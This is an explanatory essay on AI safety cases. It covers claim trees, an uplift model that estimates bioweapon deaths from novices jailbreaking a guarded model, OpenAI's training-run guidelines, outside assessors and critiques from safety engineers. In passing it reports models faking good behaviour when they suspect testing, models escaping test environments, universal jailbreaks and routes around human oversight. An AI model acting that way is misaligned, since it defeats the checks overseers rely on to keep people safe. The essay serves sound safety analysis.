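The requirements are part of the objectives, and the safeguards appear in the arguments that those objectives are met. The developer has to show that R1 holds, using its output classifier as part of the argument, but doesn't have to prove that the classifier is good in itself. The safety case stays useful only while the product stays within its scope. If the developer gives the model a web browser, the old safety case no longer covers the product.

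*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, strong controls would prevent one, the system is trustworthy although it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The invented developer's tests suggest that its model could help novices, so it can't argue inability and has to rely on its controls. The AI Security Institute also mentions strengthening society's defences, for instance by hardening critical infrastructure, so that misuse does less damage.

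### What the matrix leaves out

Each row of the traceability matrix starts with a requirement that the matrix does not justify. R1's 200 hours cover a novice who works 15 hours a week and stops after three months. A novice who continued at that rate for a year would spend 780 hours. If many novices persist that long, the developer can fill every cell and still add an unacceptable amount of risk.

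The entries also need interpreting. An entry such as "Output classifier, 96%" is reassuring only if the other safeguards catch most of the remaining 4% and attackers can't retry indefinitely. Feakins and colleagues find a similar gap in a published safety case template, which supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly with evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough.

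### A claim tree for R1

To write those missing steps, the developer can put its conclusion at the top of a tree and split it into smaller claims, until someone can test or judge each one. With an invented cap of ten deaths a year, the tree for R1 might look like this:

- Top claim: the model adds no more than ten expected deaths a year from biological attacks by novices.
  1. The model raises this risk only by helping novices through the developer's products.
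  2. No novice gets ten usable answers within 200 hours on any product.
     - The 50 test questions represent the help a novice would need.
     - The testers were at least as skilled and well equipped as a novice, and they wanted to succeed.
     - The safeguards in the test were no stronger than those on the products.
     - The model treats testers as it treats real users.
  3. If claim 2 is true, the novices who persist for longer, or who manage with fewer answers, add no more than ten expected deaths a year.
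  4. Claim 2 will remain true, because staff repair bypasses in time (R3), nobody steals the weights (R2) and nobody switches off the safeguards.

The argument for the top claim depends on all four numbered claims. If the developer is 95% sure of each, and its doubts are independent, it can be only about 81% sure of all four (0.95⁴). A false claim wouldn't necessarily make the product dangerous, but it would leave the developer without a good reason to call the product safe.

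Most of the work on R1 so far supports claim 2. Claim 3 needs separate evidence about how many people try to build a weapon and how easily they give up.

### From hours of attack to expected deaths

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues is the most detailed public attempt to support a claim like the third. Red team members attack a safeguarded assistant, and each produces a curve of harmful requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer adjusts the curves for safeguards it tested separately, such as account bans, and combines them into one trend. It then uses an *uplift model* to estimate from this trend how much harm the assistant adds.

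The model has seven inputs:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| Damage per successful attempt | The same experts |
| How long novices persist before giving up | The same experts |
| Chance of success after a given time, without the assistant | The same experts |
| Chance of success after a given time, with the assistant unguarded | Experts, using tests of dangerous abilities |
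| Requests a novice makes per day with the unguarded assistant | Experts, using the same tests |
| Extra time needed to get past the safeguards for a given number of requests | The red team |

Only the last one measures the safeguards. The developer then calculates:

expected harm per year = attempts × damage per success × average chance of success

The average accounts for differences in how long novices persist. The developer calculates the harm in a world without the assistant and in a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, which must stay below the threshold T.

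In the model's estimate of the chance of success with safeguards, a novice makes the same progress as without them but takes longer. If 60 requests and the related work take 30 days without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards 60 times adds 90 days, the novice reaches the same point after 120 days.

Clymer and colleagues provide formulas and an online calculator. To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, suppose that 100 novices a year attempt an attack, and that each success kills 5,000 people. Ninety give up after 200 hours and ten after 1,000 hours. With an unguarded model, a novice would use one answer for every five hours of work. Suppose also that R1 is only just met, so each answer takes another 20 hours to get, and five hours of progress takes 25 hours. In 1,000 hours, a novice then makes only as much progress as they would have made in 200 hours with the unguarded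 model.

| | No model | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after 200 hours | 0 | 0.05% | 0 |
| Chance of success after 1,000 hours | 0.02% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.002 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 1,225 | 25 |

The safeguards prevent almost 99% of the deaths the unguarded model would have added. But the guarded model still adds 15 deaths a year (25 − 10), which is over the cap of ten, so the developer has missed its objective despite meeting R1. If the experts had guessed 50 attempts instead of 100, the model would add 7.5 deaths a year and the developer could release it with the same filters.

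The example also exposes a weakness in R1. It assumes that every answer takes 20 hours, but a tester might spend 200 hours finding one universal jailbreak and then get every answer with no further effort. R1 would still hold, but a novice with 1,000 hours would have 800 left to use an effectively unguarded model. The developer should therefore keep each tester's whole curve, as Clymer and colleagues do, and not only the time of the tenth answer.

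The published formula for risk without the assistant appears to contain a misprint, because it uses the success rate for the unguarded assistant. With the invented figures, the formula would make the guarded model appear to save 1,200 lives a year.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the possible harm from AI that enables another ten in every hundred science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). Safeguards that removed 99% of the added risk would still leave 120 expected deaths a year, and someone would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

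### After the release

The estimate has to change as attackers learn, so Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release. The team can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as criminals might. If the estimate is on course to exceed T, the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access.

The developer can find out how quickly it must act by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. The risk rises gradually, because novices still need months to finish their projects. In the paper's example, the risk takes three months to pass T, and the developer has given itself one month to respond. The invented developer could use this method to replace the 72-hour placeholder in R3 with a deadline it can defend. The method doesn't help if a jailbreak would let someone cause the harm within days, a case that Clymer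 and colleagues leave for future work.

### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that a developer can choose them so that any error overstates the risk. That will be difficult for several of them:

- *The number of attempts is fixed.* A famous jailbreak could attract people who would never have tried otherwise. The simulation assumes that it doesn't.
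- *Attempts are independent.* One person who succeeds could post instructions for everyone else.
- *Extra requests on the same day don't help.* Someone with a working jailbreak could ask many saved-up questions at once, which is also a weakness in Anthropic's argument for ASL-3.
- *The assistant matters only because of the time an attempt takes.* It might also encourage a discouraged novice to continue.

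Four of the claims in the published tree rest on expert assessment alone, including the claim that the test requests are representative. Expert judgment is often the best evidence available, but a developer can choose its experts. Clymer and colleagues also warn against too much caution, because a model that always predicted disaster would burden companies, and they would learn to ignore it.

Some of the evidence is already out of date. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues could argue that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A developer could not reuse that argument for a model like Astra, which often suspects it is being tested.

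### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues concerns a product about to go on sale, but OpenAI's worst incidents happened inside the company. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any such run. It published guidelines, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

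The safety case for a training run covers three layers of protection:

| Layer | What the team documents |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Automatic and human reviews of the training data, repair of exercises that a model could pass by cheating, and checks for models that change their behaviour when they recognise a test |
| Containment | Several layers of security around the isolated environment, continuous red-teaming, and tamper-proof records of what the agents did |
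| Monitoring | Monitors that reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour, with a deadline for responding to each priority alert |

The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The team writes the safety case before it starts or continues the run.
2. Another member of staff writes a *dissent report*, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
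3. Senior leaders review the safety case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert before its deadline. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, staff activate a plan to pause every affected run.
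5. After a serious incident, researchers look for its cause by changing or repeating parts of the training. OpenAI notifies affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publishes its findings and planned improvements when the investigation ends.

The individual vetoes are stricter than OpenAI's procedure for releases, in which the Safety Advisory Group only advises. But everyone with a veto is a company executive. The guidelines also make a senior leader directly responsible for each run's safety case and include safety in performance reviews, which should help if the reviews reward stopping a run as well as finishing one.

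The automatic pause might not have shortened the 20 September incident, because a person began checking that alert within minutes and the delay came afterwards.

OpenAI's internal oversight bodies can see the safety cases, and auditors get enough access to verify them. OpenAI promises the public only the results of investigations into serious incidents. Outsiders may therefore never see the safety case for a run that went well or whose problems went unnoticed.

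### What is in force

Several of these ideas are still proposals. In early December 2026, the position was roughly this:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| California's duty to publish a safety framework and follow it | Law, but it doesn't require a safety case |
| Google DeepMind's safety cases for models that reach a critical level for misuse | Company policy |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Company policy |
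| OpenAI's guidelines for training runs | Published as early best practices; OpenAI was introducing them internally in September |
| Proof of adequate safeguards at thresholds shared by all developers | Proposed by OpenAI |
| Safety cases as a way to check compliance with future regulation | Proposed to governments by Buhl and colleagues |

OpenAI calls safety cases for training an "aspirational north star". Its existing framework for California and European law mainly covers released models, and OpenAI applies it to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A team that ignored a dissent report would therefore break an internal rule, but probably not the law.

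The shared thresholds are at an even earlier stage. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model. It has not said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

### Risk reports and outside assessors

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a safety case is its risk report, which describes what its models can do, how it guards against the dangers and how much risk it thinks remains. In a safety case, a developer sets a standard and argues that the system meets it, whereas Anthropic can describe the risk as moderate or uncertain in a risk report without failing to meet a standard. This makes it easier to be candid, but the reader has to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

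Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's conclusion that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the 186-page August 2026 report. The argument depends largely on that condition. After the breaches during Anthropic's own evaluations, readers need to know whether the safeguards were running everywhere and whether they were strong.

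METR reviewed the report and found in November that Anthropic had understated how much its research was accelerating. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Risk reports go through an internal review first, so METR's finding is good evidence that outsiders can catch problems insiders miss.

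METR could do this because it had unusual access. Anthropic explained the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI announced a different one a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six members of METR's staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
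| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions | The assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. They can pursue a question into any area, while an assessor with an agreed scope may have to stop when the question goes beyond it. OpenAI's arrangement brings in more kinds of expertise, and its four organisations are less likely to all miss the same problem. Anthropic also has other evaluators, but they have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

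Neither arrangement lets the public check everything. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's judgment instead of following its argument.

Access also depends on the company's goodwill. In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, including a former co-leader of its safety cases programme, wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they acted within the norms of their jobs and that their dismissal has made colleagues afraid to speak. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, and urged the company to keep its chief executive Sam Altman's promise of "ongoing, employee-like access" for independent evaluators.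 METR was among the four organisations OpenAI named in November, which partly answers that fear. The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but the concern about colleagues matters for the dissent reports, because an employee who fears being fired is unlikely to write a harsh one.

### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release.

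An aircraft is safe to fly because its designers reduced the chance of harm at every stage. Engineers also test the engines, for example against bird strikes, but these tests are only one part of the argument that the aircraft is safe. An AI developer that relies on testing a finished model can show only that it failed to find a problem.

This weakens one of the main reasons researchers give for using safety cases, which is that they have worked in other dangerous industries. That record is no guide to a method that leaves out much of what those industries do. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. Some people at AI companies also look to older industries. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency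 work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants.

The example from Clymer and colleagues does continue after release, and they describe a safety case as an ongoing process. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues deliberately focused on deployment but noted that developers could adapt their framework to training. OpenAI's September guidelines similarly require an argument before a training run starts. These points would only partly satisfy Feakins and colleagues at York, who also object to separate safety cases for separate stages because they can hide how a choice in one stage affects the next.

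Another reply is that AI developers are less able to explain how their design choices make a system safe. An aircraft engineer can explain why a stronger fan blade survives a bird strike. The invented developer can explain why it filtered its training data, but it still has to test the model to find out what it learned despite the filtering. Frontier safety cases will therefore probably have to rely more on testing than aircraft safety cases do.

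A developer should begin its safety case before training, so that it considers how a novice might misuse the finished model while it can still remove the relevant data. Feakins and colleagues say a safety case should cover, for example, changes to training that limit a model's weapons abilities.

### Arguing backwards from the release

A team that already has a launch date may look for an argument that permits the launch, and presenting that argument as a safety case makes it look respectable. Developers do face pressure to launch on time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments, and that the executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed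 to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report.

Even honest reviewers can approve a bad argument if they see enough versions of it. Suppose they accept an unsound safety case 20% of the time, and the team revises and resubmits it after each rejection. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that they accept at least one of five unsound versions is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The final document might look excellent, partly because the team has learned what the reviewers object to.

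The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to the versions developed for AI. They concede that the researchers behind those versions test rigorously and don't aim to produce documents that just confirm a decision. Greenblatt's worry still seems justified for a company under commercial pressure, which can follow a sound method while wanting to confirm a decision it has already made.

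MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that any list of worrying scenarios will be incomplete, possibly in fatal ways, because a very capable system may do things nobody could have expected. Good motives wouldn't solve this problem. The objection applies to Claim 1 of the R1 tree, which says that the model adds to the risk in only one way. MIRI wants developers to estimate the total risk of an approach and stop if the risk exceeds the expected benefits. That is sensible, but the estimate would have to include the same unexpected dangers, so it would be at least as uncertain as the safety case.

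Developers can make it harder to argue backwards from the conclusion they want. The invented developer has already set what counts as failing R1. It can also have someone with no stake in sales write a dissent report, keep every rejected version of the safety case, and show all the versions to an outside assessor. An assessor may find nothing wrong with the fifth version on its own, but seeing all five lets them ask whether the team made the product safer between versions or only improved the wording.
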